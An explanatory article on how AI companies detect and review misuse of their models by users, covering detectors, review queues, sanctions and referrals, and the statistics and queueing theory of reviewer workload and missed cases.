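# Automated detectors and human review queues for AI misuse

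## How flagged AI traffic reaches a human reviewer

AI companies forbid some uses of their models, such as fraud, malware, the sexual exploitation of children and the planning of violence, and they monitor traffic to enforce those rules. Software does most of this monitoring. A *detector* is any automated system that scores traffic for possible misuse: a classifier, a language model acting as judge, or a program that matches traffic against a list of known material. When the score is high enough, the detector marks the conversation or account with a *flag*. Flagged cases wait in a *review queue*, an ordered list, for a human reviewer who decides what to do about them. Banks screen card payments and social media companies screen posts in similar ways.

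Each company decides for itself what counts as misuse. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out its rules in *Usage policies* (2026), and people who break or circumvent them may lose access to its systems. Some of the activity that reviewers act on is legal but breaks the company's terms.

### Why people cannot read everything

There is too much AI traffic for people to read all of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that its detectors must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models take in and produce. One trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words, enough to keep some 25,000 people reading full time for a year. Anthropic adds that the detectors must do this without using too much computing power or penalising too much harmless use.

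Companies also restrict their own staff, because people put medical, legal and commercial secrets into these systems. According to Anthropic's privacy page for its Mythos-class models, no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after a flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Microsoft has a similar rule for Azure, the cloud service through which businesses use models from OpenAI and others. Its reviewers need a manager's approval and can open only material that its monitoring system has flagged or that forms part of a suspicious pattern. Under these rules, the detectors determine what reviewers can look at, so adding reviewers would not widen that range.

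### One conversation, from score to outcome

Suppose a user tells a chatbot she is writing a crime novel. She asks about plot for an hour, then asks how long a certain sedative takes to work and whether a routine autopsy would show it.

Detectors score the exchange. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists among the company's tools. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to give a score for some category of content. A reasoning model works through the case in text before giving a verdict, which takes more computing time. A blocklist is a list of forbidden items, such as words or web addresses. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so it finds only what somebody has already identified. For images that nobody has catalogued, OpenAI uses a classifier from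 the child-safety organisation Thorn, according to *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025).

The lists would probably not flag the novelist. A violence classifier might score her last two questions at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a malware classifier might score them close to 0. Anthropic runs several such classifiers at once, each a Claude model with special instructions or extra training for a particular kind of violation.

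The *threshold* is the score above which a detector raises a flag. The novelist's conversation gets a flag at a violence threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Without a flag, it reaches a reviewer only if it comes in by another route, such as a user report. OpenAI commits to reviewing reports from users and outsiders in *Transparency & content moderation*. Anthropic uses user reports alongside its detectors in the part of its service that falls under EU platform law, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Its investigators also work from partners' tips and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. But a private conversation with a chatbot usually involves no second person who could report it, so reviewers depend more on flags than they do on a social network.

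The next step is *triage*, which means deciding which cases people review, in what order, and who reviews them. A flag does not guarantee that a person will look at the case. Microsoft's abuse-monitoring documentation for Azure describes a *cascade*, a series of two or more detectors in which each examines only what the previous one flagged. Classifiers and pattern-finding algorithms come first. By default, an AI model then checks their verdict on the flagged material, which Microsoft may sample. According to the documentation, human review "might be introduced" when this automated review does not meet a confidence threshold in a complex case, or when no automated review is available. The AI step first appears in the change log of Microsoft's data-privacy page in November 2024.

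Which reviewer takes a case can depend on the type of harm. Across its services, Microsoft has reviewers who may specialise in certain harms or work on a single product. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes separate pipelines for users who plan to hurt others, with a small team authorised to ban accounts.

If the novelist's case reaches a human reviewer, the reviewer has more to go on than the two questions. OpenAI's reviewers assess the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI says this is because automated systems can pick up a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. Forty pages of draft manuscript earlier in the conversation would suggest that the questions were research for a novel. If the user had instead talked the previous week about a hated brother-in-law and his sleeping pills, the same questions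 would suggest that the user meant to harm him.

The reviewer then chooses an outcome. OpenAI's reviewers can dismiss or lower the priority of a case that looks low-risk or breaks no rule. If they find a violation, OpenAI's listed sanctions range from a warning to loss of the account, depending on factors that include severity and earlier violations. After a ban, the company may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Microsoft, whose customers are mostly businesses with users of their own, emails the customer about the problem and typically gives them a chance to explain or fix it before any suspension, unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

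The rules for child sexual abuse material have been stricter. In 2025 OpenAI said that it banned anyone who tried to generate or upload such material and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse. In November 2026 it announced what it calls interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that users who ask ChatGPT for material that sexualises children now get a warning screen and a 24-hour suspension, and that repeat offenders risk permanent removal. It is unclear how this fits with the immediate ban, though the warnings may cover requests that fall below the company's threshold for reporting.

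OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases more deeply. Staff assess the level of risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. The investigation can end in a *referral*, a company's report of a user to the police or another authority. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it "may" refer a case when reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026 its wording was broader. It said that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm, even if the user has not spelled out the target, means and timing. The right threshold for referral is the central question in the Tumbler Ridge case in Canada, in which OpenAI reviewed a flagged account and did not report it.

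The contents of a referral also matter. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) recounts press coverage of a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested over an alleged plan to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, discussed with ChatGPT over two months. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies the accusation and argues that OpenAI supplied the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right, the Brazilian investigators had less context than OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to use.

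Users can contest a sanction. OpenAI may reassess the case using any information the user adds, and it reverses the decision if the appeal succeeds. Anthropic also lets banned users request a review. Appeals can correct wrongful bans, but not cases where a reviewer wrongly dismissed real misuse, because those users have no reason to appeal.

Finally, the reviewer labels the traffic "misuse" or "harmless", and the company can use that label to improve the detector, either as a new training example or as evidence that a threshold is too high or too low. The companies are vague about this step. Anthropic says it uses findings from its investigations to improve its classifiers and policies. OpenAI says it strengthens its detection methods in response to observed usage. Microsoft's reviewers "confirm or correct" the automated verdict, but Microsoft doesn't say in its documentation whether a correction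 changes anything beyond that case.

### Four measures

A detector's quality depends on four numbers that are easy to confuse. The table shows results for a hypothetical detector run on a million conversations, 1,000 of which are actually misuse.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

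The *base rate* is the share of all traffic that is misuse (here 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%). *Recall* is the share of misuse that the detector flags (900 out of 1,000, or 90%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless traffic that the detector flags (9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%). *Precision* is the share of flagged traffic that is misuse (900 out of 10,890, or about 8%).

A detector that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations still sends reviewers a queue in which about eleven of every twelve cases are false alarms. This happens because the base rate of misuse is low. With 999 harmless conversations for each harmful one, even 1% of the harmless conversations far outnumber the real cases. If misuse were ten times as common, the same detector would flag 9,000 real cases and 9,900 harmless ones, and its precision would be 48%. A company therefore cannot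 apply a precision figure from a test set to live traffic without knowing how common misuse is in each.

Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, but produces more false positives. A better detector can improve precision or recall without worsening the other. In early tests with partners, Technopolis News reports, OpenAI's new image classifier for child abuse material flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones. Recall was therefore unchanged, and precision rose by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9, which agrees with the report's statement that flagged images were twice as likely to be abusive. This ratio doesn't give the actual precision, and a reviewer's working day would be very different if precision rose from 5% to 10% than if it rose from 45% to 90%.

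### Blocking a reply, and judging an account

So far, the novelist has received her answers or refusals before any reviewer was involved. Detectors serve two purposes, and they work at a different speed for each. One is to stop or change a reply while the model is producing it. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's prompt when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply altogether. Microsoft's filters, called Guardrails, also run while the model processes the request. This happens too fast for a person to take part. Errors also do fairly little harm, since a user who gets a mistaken refusal can usually rephrase.

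Review after the fact is slower than blocking a reply, and its consequences are heavier because the user can lose their account or be visited by the police. Blocking and review can use the same systems. Microsoft, for example, also uses its classifier signals to search for patterns of abuse. The decisions are still separate, so a company may block a reply and never look at the account, or let a reply through and ban the user a week later.

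A second distinction is between judging a message and judging an account. Some misuse is visible only across many messages. Anthropic gives the example of automated influence operations, in which each post may look ordinary. To find such cases, it uses *hierarchical summarisation*, in which a model summarises each interaction and a further step analyses the summaries together to find concerns about the account as a whole. Judging the whole account can also lead to mistakes, because one alarming message can look harmless against months of ordinary use.

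"Account" can mean different things. Azure's abuse monitoring works at the level of the customer's resource, which may serve thousands of people, so one abusive user can put a whole business under suspicion. Microsoft has offered customers a separate tool that calculates an abuse score for each user if the customer sends a user identifier with the requests.

Judging accounts also requires keeping data, or at least analysing it across conversations, and many customers dislike that. Anthropic keeps prompts and replies for its Mythos-class models for 30 days because, it says, espionage and extortion campaigns show up only across many requests. According to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026), the policy unsettled some businesses with sensitive data. In August 2026, OpenAI began previewing its alternative, Private Safety Processing,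 with selected customers. An AI agent looks for abuse across several conversations, such as a malware project split into innocent-looking pieces, and OpenAI receives only signals. OpenAI may then ask the customer for more context, and the customer may choose to share the data.

Under its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic has since moved human review to the customer, whose own employees review flagged cases. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that activity data stays in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic still runs the detection, but its staff do no human review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. An advantage for a bank or a law firm is that its employees already have clearance to read the material. However, a reviewer may be judging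 a colleague, and Anthropic can use the verdict to improve its detectors only if the customer shares it.

Microsoft lets some customers apply for monitoring without human review. Automated review may continue, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate. If a customer's traffic then shows signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit their access or ask them to turn human review back on.

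### Which cases a person sees

When there are more flags than reviewers can handle, a company has to choose which to review. It can prioritize cases the detector classified with low confidence, cases that would do the most harm if the flag were correct, or accounts that have been flagged repeatedly.

The rules pick different cases from a queue that holds a possible spam message with a score of 0.5, a conversation about a weapon of mass destruction with a score of 0.05, and an account with twelve spam flags, each with a score of 0.2. This example assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that one in five cases with a score of 0.2 is real. The first rule picks the single spam message, because 0.5 is the most uncertain score. The second rule multiplies probability by harm. If the harm of one spam message counts as 1 and that of the weapon as 100, which is surely a large understatement, the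 single message gets 0.5, the weapon 5 and the account 2.4, so the weapon goes first. The third rule picks the account. If its twelve flags are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%.

Each rule has a weakness. Sending reviewers the doubtful cases makes good use of their judgement and resembles *active learning*, the practice of choosing which cases people label so that a detector improves fastest. But it does nothing about cases in which the detector is confident and wrong. Ranking by harm works only if the most harmful categories have a low threshold, since otherwise a case that scores 0.05 is never flagged. Repeated flags are seldom independent. A nurse who asks about drug doses every day may be flagged twelve times because of the same error, and the 93% figure is then far too high.

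The companies do not publish their routing rules, so readers have to infer them from descriptions of how the systems are designed. These descriptions are hedged with "may" and "might", and they give no thresholds, queue lengths or numbers of reviewers. They are decent evidence of which stages exist, but weak evidence of how often a case passes through each one.

Microsoft's text is the most explicit, and it combines all three rules. Frequency, severity and apparent intent, such as repeated attempts to get round a model's safeguards, first raise the score for potential abuse. A person then reviews the traffic only if the automated review is uncertain. On this reading, a customer could receive a notice without anyone having read the traffic if the automated review confirms abuse with high confidence.

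OpenAI tends to prioritize human review by potential harm, with special pipelines for planned violence and a further stage for potentially serious cases. Repetition is one factor in choosing a sanction, which happens after routing. It is less clear how many flags a person sees. According to OpenAI's April 2026 statement on violence, trained staff assess an account or conversation when the system flags it. According to its general moderation page, updated a week later, the team "may" review flagged content. Both can be true if OpenAI reviews flags for violence more fully than other flags.

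Anthropic's clearest statement on routing is also its oldest, an undated page titled *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*. The company tracks users who break its rules and has thresholds that trigger automated actions and reviews, which looks like the rule about repeated flags. It also queues human reviews for "edge cases", which is the rule about doubt. According to the same page, people also review cases to audit the automated systems, a purpose that fits none of the three rules. An audit can find a detector's high-confidence mistakes, provided that the sample includes high-confidence cases. Anthropic does not say whether it also audits traffic that no detector flagged. Microsoft's access rule bars its reviewers from such traffic unless it belongs to a suspicious pattern, and at OpenAI, experts review suspected child exploitation only after a classifier flags it.

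## Mathematical models of reviewer workload

The hypothetical detector in the table above scanned a million conversations, of which one in a thousand was misuse. A large service handles far more traffic, and the most serious kinds of misuse are probably much rarer. Simple arithmetic can show how these differences affect a review queue, and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can show what happens when cases arrive faster than people can review them. Both methods use assumed rates, so they can show which quantities matter and by how much, but not the actual rates at any company.

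### From base rate to reviewer hours

Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Out of all traffic, the detector correctly flags a share b × r and wrongly flags a share (1 − b) × f. This gives:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

A hypothetical service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are misuse, so the base rate b is 0.00001. Its detector is a fast classifier with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, so it flags 950 of the misuse conversations and 99,999 harmless ones. Of these 100,949 flags, 0.94% are real misuse. At three minutes per flag, review takes about 5,050 hours a day, which would require about 720 people each spending seven hours a day reviewing.

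Nearly all of this work comes from false positives. Halving the false-positive rate would almost halve the review hours, whereas perfect recall would add only 50 flags and raise precision to 0.99%. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless conversations.

The length of such a queue is also a poor measure of how much misuse there is. If misuse rose tenfold, to 10,000 conversations a day, the classifier would raise about 109,500 flags, an increase of 8%. A manager who watched only the total could easily mistake the increase for ordinary variation.

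### Adding a second detector

A cascade like the one Microsoft documents for Azure can reduce reviewers' workload. Suppose a language model judges every conversation the classifier flags. Running it on all 100 million conversations would cost too much, but the 100,949 flagged ones are manageable. If the judge has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate on these, it passes 855 of the 950 real cases and about 2,000 of the 99,999 false alarms to human reviewers.

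| | Classifier alone | Classifier, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flags reaching reviewers each day | 100,949 | 2,855 |
| Real misuse among them | 950 | 855 |
| Precision | 0.94% | 30% |
| Reviewer hours a day | 5,050 | 143 |
| Overall recall | 95% | 85.5% |

The workload falls by 97%, to what about 20 people can handle, but the service misses 145 real cases a day instead of 50. The company cannot count these missed cases from its queue because they never enter it, and estimating their number is a separate statistical problem.

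Before any detector runs, the odds that a conversation is misuse are 1 to 99,999. Each flag multiplies the odds by the detector's recall divided by its false-positive rate, which is 950 for the classifier and 45 for the judge. After both flags, the odds are about 0.43 to 1, a probability of about 30%.

This multiplication assumes that the judge's errors do not depend on the classifier's. The judge must be no more likely to err on a harmless conversation that the classifier wrongly flagged than on any other harmless conversation, and the same must hold for real misuse. This assumption is doubtful because both may wrongly flag a crime novel, for instance, especially if the company trained them on similar examples. If the judge passed 20% of the classifier's false alarms to reviewers instead of 2%, reviewers would get about 20,900 cases a day, 4% of them real, and would need about 1,040 hours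 to review them.

If the classifier's and the judge's errors are related, the estimate of the review queue could be far more wrong than the estimate of recall. Suppose the company measured the judge's 90% recall and 2% false-positive rate on a random sample of all traffic, not on what the classifier flags. The judge would then recognise 900 of the 1,000 real cases, including between 850 and 900 of the 950 that the classifier catches. Overall recall would therefore lie between 85% and 90% however the errors are related. But 2% of all harmless traffic is about two million conversations, and these could include all of the classifier's 99,999 false alarms or none of them. The daily queue could therefore be anywhere from about 850 cases to about 100,900, and at the upper end the judge would save almost no labour.

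The company can use its own queue to estimate the judge's false-positive rate on material the classifier flags. Almost all of that material is harmless, so the rate is close to the share of the classifier's flags that the judge passes on to reviewers and the reviewers then dismiss.

### How a backlog forms

Suppose the company's reviewers can handle 3,000 cases a day and usually receive 2,855. If flags rise by 10%, to about 3,140 a day, about 140 cases are left over each day. After 30 days, some 4,200 cases are waiting, and a new case waits nearly a day and a half. When flags return to their old level, the team has spare capacity for only 145 cases a day, so it needs another month to clear the backlog.

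*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the standard condition for avoiding this. Let λ be the number of cases that arrive per day, a the share that the automated system passes to people, k the number of reviewers and μ the number of cases each can finish in a day. The load is

ρ = (λ × a) / (k × μ)

and it must stay below 1, or the queue grows without limit. In the example, ρ is 0.95 before the rise and 1.05 after it.

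Some cases have to wait even when the load is below 1, because flags arrive irregularly and some reviews take longer than others. In the simplest textbook model, with a single reviewer and a load of ρ, the average number of cases waiting or under review is ρ / (1 − ρ). That is 4 at a load of 80%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%, so a team that is always busy has little room for an unusually heavy week. The model also assumes that cases arrive independently of one another. Real flags probably come in bursts, for instance when a new way around an AI model's safeguards spreads online, and bursts make the waits longer.

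A cascade of classifier and judge makes the queue far more sensitive to surges in misuse than the classifier alone does. If misuse rose tenfold, it would pass on about 10,550 cases a day, more than three times what the team can handle. Managers would notice at once, which they would not with the classifier alone, but 7,550 cases would still be unread at the end of the first day.

An overloaded review team can hurry, let cases wait or accept fewer of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, rules out hurrying. It caps the total time reviewers spend in each period, for example at 100 hours a week, and they take cases in order of arrival, so overload leads to delays. The cap has to apply to time actually spent, because if an institution admitted cases by their estimated length and insisted on finishing them all, every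 underestimate would add to the reviewers' load. The paper on conformal prediction instead allows the automated system more errors when reviewers are at capacity, so it refers fewer cases to them but more mistakes go unreviewed.

### Who waits

If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, all cases wait about equally long. A priority order changes which cases wait. Suppose 300 of the 3,140 daily flags concern violence and 2,840 concern spam. If reviewers always take violence first, those cases use a tenth of the daily capacity of 3,000 reviews and hardly wait at all. Reviewers can then handle 2,700 spam cases a day, so the whole daily surplus of 140 is spam. If they also rank spam by score, new cases keep moving ahead of the lowest-scoring ones, which are never reviewed. The total number of waiting cases is the same as with arrival order, as long as all reviews take equally long.

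Social media platforms face the same choice with posts, and a harmful post does more harm the more people see it before it is reviewed. In *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025) describe three ways platforms order posts for review. Two of the four researchers work at Meta, which owns Facebook.

- Some systems rank posts by the probability of a violation. A near-certain violation that hardly anyone sees then goes ahead of a doubtful post with a huge audience.
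- Others multiply that probability by the views in the latest period. A post that is about to spread waits until it has spread.
- Others multiply it by the predicted remaining views. A post with a small chance of a vast audience goes to the front, although it will most likely fizzle out.

A small example from the paper shows why the last two rankings can waste reviewers' time. One text post and one video arrive in each period, and a reviewer can handle one of them. An unreviewed text does 2 units of harm per period for five periods. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period. After that, half of the videos do no more harm, and the other half do 6 units in each of the next four periods. Nobody can tell the two kinds of video apart on arrival. Both rankings always choose the new video, because it has the higher current harm (3 against 2) and the higher expected total (15 against 10).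 All the texts then go unreviewed, which results in 10 units of harm per period. It is better to let each new video wait one period and review it only if it is spreading. Each video then does 3 units of harm and half the texts go unreviewed, for an average of 8 units per period.

Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a general rule by assigning a value, γ, to a reviewer's slot. The rule ranks each waiting post by its current harm plus its expected future harm, with the harm on any future path capped at γ because a reviewer could still step in later, using a slot worth γ. Their simple version multiplies the probability of a violation by the sum of recent views and predicted remaining views, with the prediction capped at γ. They simulated it with the real viewing histories of YouTube videos and invented violation probabilities. The rule needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours than the existing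 orderings to prevent the same number of harmful views.

The saving may not carry over to chatbots. A private conversation has no view count, and the closest equivalent is what the user might do next. Waiting can still provide useful information, such as whether a user who asked about a poison comes back to ask about doses. But the rule requires an estimate of the harm done while the case waits, and nobody has a good estimate for planned violence.

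### Deciding which cases join the queue

Priority rules apply to cases already in the review queue. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) also models the earlier decision about which cases should enter it.

In their model, time is divided into short periods, and at most one post arrives in each. The software can identify the post's type, meaning features such as its wording, but not whether the post is harmful. Each post has a cost for every period it stays online, which is positive if the post is harmful and negative if the platform is better off with it. Posts of the same type can have different costs, and only human review reveals a given post's cost. After a certain lifetime, people stop viewing the post and it no longer matters. For an AI company, a conversation would take the place of the post, and its lifetime would be roughly how long the user could keep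 doing harm if nobody intervened.

The software immediately keeps or removes each post, decides whether to add it to the review queue, and chooses which queued post the next free reviewer gets. A reviewer can later reverse the decision to keep or remove a post.

Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds to decide which posts reviewers see. The software removes posts that score above the upper threshold, keeps those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng give two reasons why this wastes reviewer capacity.

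A score near the middle does not always mean that a review would help. Suppose keeping any post of some type does a net harm of exactly 0.1. The average is close to zero, so the type falls between the thresholds, but removing these posts is always right and a review never changes anything. In another type, nine posts out of ten have a net harm of −3 and the tenth has a net harm of 17. The average is −1, so the software may keep them all without review, including the one in ten that is very harmful.

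Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to how busy the reviewers are. The queue fills up at busy times because too many posts fall between the thresholds. At quiet times, reviewers sit idle while posts just outside the thresholds go unchecked.

Their alternative compares the expected loss from not reviewing a post with the congestion the post would add. If the software keeps every post of type k, it loses the average harm of the bad ones. If it removes them all, it loses the average value of the good ones. Call the smaller of these two losses r_k (it has nothing to do with recall), and the lifetime ℓ_k. Without a review, the expected loss is r_k × ℓ_k. The number of posts of the same type already waiting, Q_k, stands in for the delay that one more would cause. The software admits the post if

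β × r_k × ℓ_k ≥ Q_k

where β sets the exchange rate between the two sides. In the main result β is 1/√(K × ℓ_max), with K the number of types and ℓ_max the longest lifetime.

With four types and lifetimes of 100 periods, for example, β is 1/20. The type with one very harmful post in ten has an r_k of 1.7, because keeping such a post causes a loss of 17 one time in ten. The left side is 8.5, so a new post of this type joins the queue if no more than eight are waiting. A post of a type with an r_k of 0.2 joins only if at most one is waiting, and a post of the type whose posts all carry a loss of 0.1 joins only if none is. When reviewers fall behind, the queue lengthens and the rule becomes stricter without anyone changing a threshold. A free reviewer takes the oldest post from the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

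Lykouris and Weng measure the rule by its average regret, the extra loss per period compared with an idealised planner who knows all arrivals and staffing in advance and has the same review capacity. They prove three things about how regret grows with the longest lifetime:

- If the software decides everything alone, or sends everything to reviewers, regret in the worst case is at least proportional to ℓ_max, written Ω(ℓ_max). When a post arrives every period and the reviewer finishes one every two periods on average, sending everything makes the queue grow until most posts expire unread.
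- Under the admission rule, regret is at most proportional to √(K × ℓ_max), written O(√(K × ℓ_max)). This holds for a fixed limit on how far the planner can shift reviewers' work in time.
- In some settings, no deterministic rule that stays the same over time can get below √ℓ_max / 6, so the square root is the best available.

If lifetimes became a hundred times longer, the worst-case regret of the two simple policies would grow at least a hundredfold, while the upper bound on the rule's regret would grow tenfold. The bounds contain unspecified constants, so a company cannot use them to calculate how many reviewers to hire. Simulations suggest that the rule does better than its bound. Lykouris and Weng ran a simulation of 500,000 periods in which the number of reviewers kept switching between nine and two. The rule's regret stayed close to zero, while all five comparison policies did much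 worse, including one that adapted to expected arrivals and staffing but ignored the actual queue.

The analysis so far assumes that the distribution of costs within each type is known. In practice the software has to estimate it from reviewers' verdicts, which it gets only for the posts it sends them. A standard remedy is to assume that reviewing a poorly known type is as valuable as the data allow. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail completely. In their example, half of all text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but videos have a much shorter lifetime. The queue of texts is always longer, so reviewers almost certainly never get to a video. The software therefore has no labels for videos, estimates their average cost at zero and leaves them all up.

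Their solution is a small extra queue for informative labels. A post enters it if the software cannot yet tell whether posts of that type are harmful on average, and the next free reviewer takes it before anything else. The queue holds only one post at a time, so labelling cannot crowd out ordinary review. The guarantee becomes Õ(√(K × ℓ_max) + K × ℓ_max/√T), where T is the number of periods and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. The second term is the extra loss from learning, and it shrinks as T grows. A further version, for services with very many types, learns from shared features and groups types by how long they take to review, so its bound does not depend on K.

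An AI company that copied the reserved queue would have people read some conversations that its detectors rate as harmless. Microsoft's access rule, for example, does not seem to allow that. The model also assumes that each type of post stays equally harmful over time, but people who misuse AI change their methods when a company bans them. Once the software classifies a type as harmless with enough confidence, the reserved queue stops taking posts of that type, so the system would be slow to detect that the type had become harmful.

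### Mistakes in sorting the queue

In Lykouris and Weng's model, the software always identifies a post's type correctly. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) examines what happens when the software sorts cases into the wrong class. These errors delay other cases. For example, if a harmless story is classed as an urgent threat, every case behind it waits longer.

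A naive scheduler assumes every predicted class is correct and prioritizes the class in which delay does the most harm, adjusted for how quickly reviewers can handle it. Lee and colleagues instead average the harm of delay over the cases each predicted class actually contains. Suppose an hour's delay does 100 units of harm for a real violence case, 50 for real malware and 1 for a false alarm. If 30% of violence flags are real, delaying one by an hour does 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 1 = 30.7 units of harm on average. If 80% of malware flags are real, the average for malware is 40.2. With equal review times, Lee and colleagues' scheduler therefore puts malware first, whereas the naive one puts violence first.

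Lee and colleagues prove that no scheduling rule does better than the corrected rule in the limit as the load approaches 100%, provided that each further hour of delay adds a larger penalty than the last. They also tested the rule in a simulation that used real reader comments from news sites and real classifier mistakes, but they chose the arrival rates, review times and delay penalties. The corrected rule's extra penalty, relative to a scheduler that knew every comment's true class, was about 30% smaller than the naive rule's.

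The same mathematics can help a company choose a detector. Lee and colleagues compared 500 variants of one classifier and found that variants with similar accuracy caused delay costs that differed by as much as 15% to 20%. Some of the less accurate variants caused lower delay costs than more accurate ones. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but delay costs depend heavily on which cases the classifier confuses.

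They also propose choosing the filter's threshold and the number of reviewers together. A filter that sends less content to review needs fewer reviewers but misses more harmful content. Their method adds up the costs of filtering, staff, misclassification and delay, and looks for the threshold with the lowest total. Companies often choose the threshold with the highest recall at some fixed precision. In the simulations, that choice also gave the lowest total cost when either filtering or hiring costs dominated, but not when several costs favored different thresholds. For AI misuse, the best threshold would depend heavily on the cost the company assigns to a missed case. The researchers also acknowledge that news events and coordinated floods of toxic content break the assumption of steady arrivals, and that error rates estimated from past reviews may be biased because they exclude cases no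 one reviewed.

### If reviewers make mistakes

Both queueing models assume that human review is always correct. Lykouris and Weng state this assumption and leave imperfect reviewers as an open question. This simplifies the models but leaves out the effects of reviewer mistakes.

In the 100-million example, a reviewer acts as a third detector, with their own recall and false-positive rate. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of real misuse and wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms (invented figures, since measuring such errors takes experiments). With the cascade, they confirm about 770 real cases and 100 harmless ones. Overall recall drops from 85.5% to 77%, and about one sanction in nine falls on an innocent user. Without the judge, the same reviewers would confirm 855 real cases and 5,000 harmless ones, so about 85% of sanctions would be wrong. A cascade therefore protects users as well as saving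 labour, because even careful reviewers wrongly confirm many cases when almost everything they see is harmless.

Reviewer error also weakens the admission rule, which counts a review as removing the whole expected loss, r_k × ℓ_k, even though an imperfect review removes only part of it. The rule therefore sends reviewers too many posts of the types they judge badly. If reviewers do worse than the software on some type, reviewing that type does harm and also takes up slots.

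Accuracy may also depend on the length of the queue. In *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of teams that check AI-assisted work, time spent on one item delays everything else in line, so careful checking causes more total delay when the queue is long. A team that cut its reviews from three minutes to two could handle 4,500 cases a day instead of 3,000. The backlog in the earlier example would clear within days, but a manager who tracked only waiting times would see the improvement and miss the extra mistakes.

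Some researchers allow for reviewers' errors. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), Alves and colleagues (2024) assign cases to several experts, each with a limited workload, using estimates of how often each expert is wrong. These estimates require cases with known answers. For AI misuse, the answer is usually another reviewer's verdict, and two reviewers with the same blind spot will agree even when both are wrong.

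Consistent errors also impair the learning part of Lykouris and Weng's method. More labels could partly make up for random mistakes. But if reviewers regularly mistake one kind of misuse for harmless traffic, each new label increases the software's confidence in the wrong answer. The software then stops sending that kind of case to the reserved queue, because it no longer classifies those cases as uncertain.

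## Statistical limits of looking only at flagged cases

In the 100-million example, the cascade of classifier and judge misses 145 real cases a day, but the company would not know that number. It could calculate precision by reviewing the flags (30%, if reviewers make no mistakes). Recall is the 855 confirmed cases divided by the total number of real cases, which the company can't learn from the queue. The queue would look the same whether the detectors had missed 10 cases or 10,000, so recall could be 99% or 8%.

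Even the precision figure holds only if reviewers read every flag or a random selection of them. If they start with the most alarming flags and never reach the rest, misuse will probably be more common among the flags they read than among the others.

### The same problem in courts and hospitals

*Selective labels* are data that contain the true answer only for the cases an earlier decision selected for checking. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge released them. If a computer model would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody can check whether the model was right.

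One solution, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Researchers start with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released. They use the model to remove the riskiest from this group until the share released matches that of a stricter judge. The court knows how all the remaining defendants behaved, so researchers can compare the model's failures with the stricter judge's. This works even if judges respond to information missing from the data, but only if courts assign cases to judges at random. It reveals nothing about defendants whom even the most lenient judge jailed. An AI company could imitate the method by lowering its flagging threshold for a random share of traffic. It would learn what the usual threshold misses between the two thresholds, but nothing about traffic below the lower one.

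Standard corrections for biased samples often fail with selective labels even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). These corrections use checked cases to represent similar unchecked ones, but some kinds of case may never have been checked.

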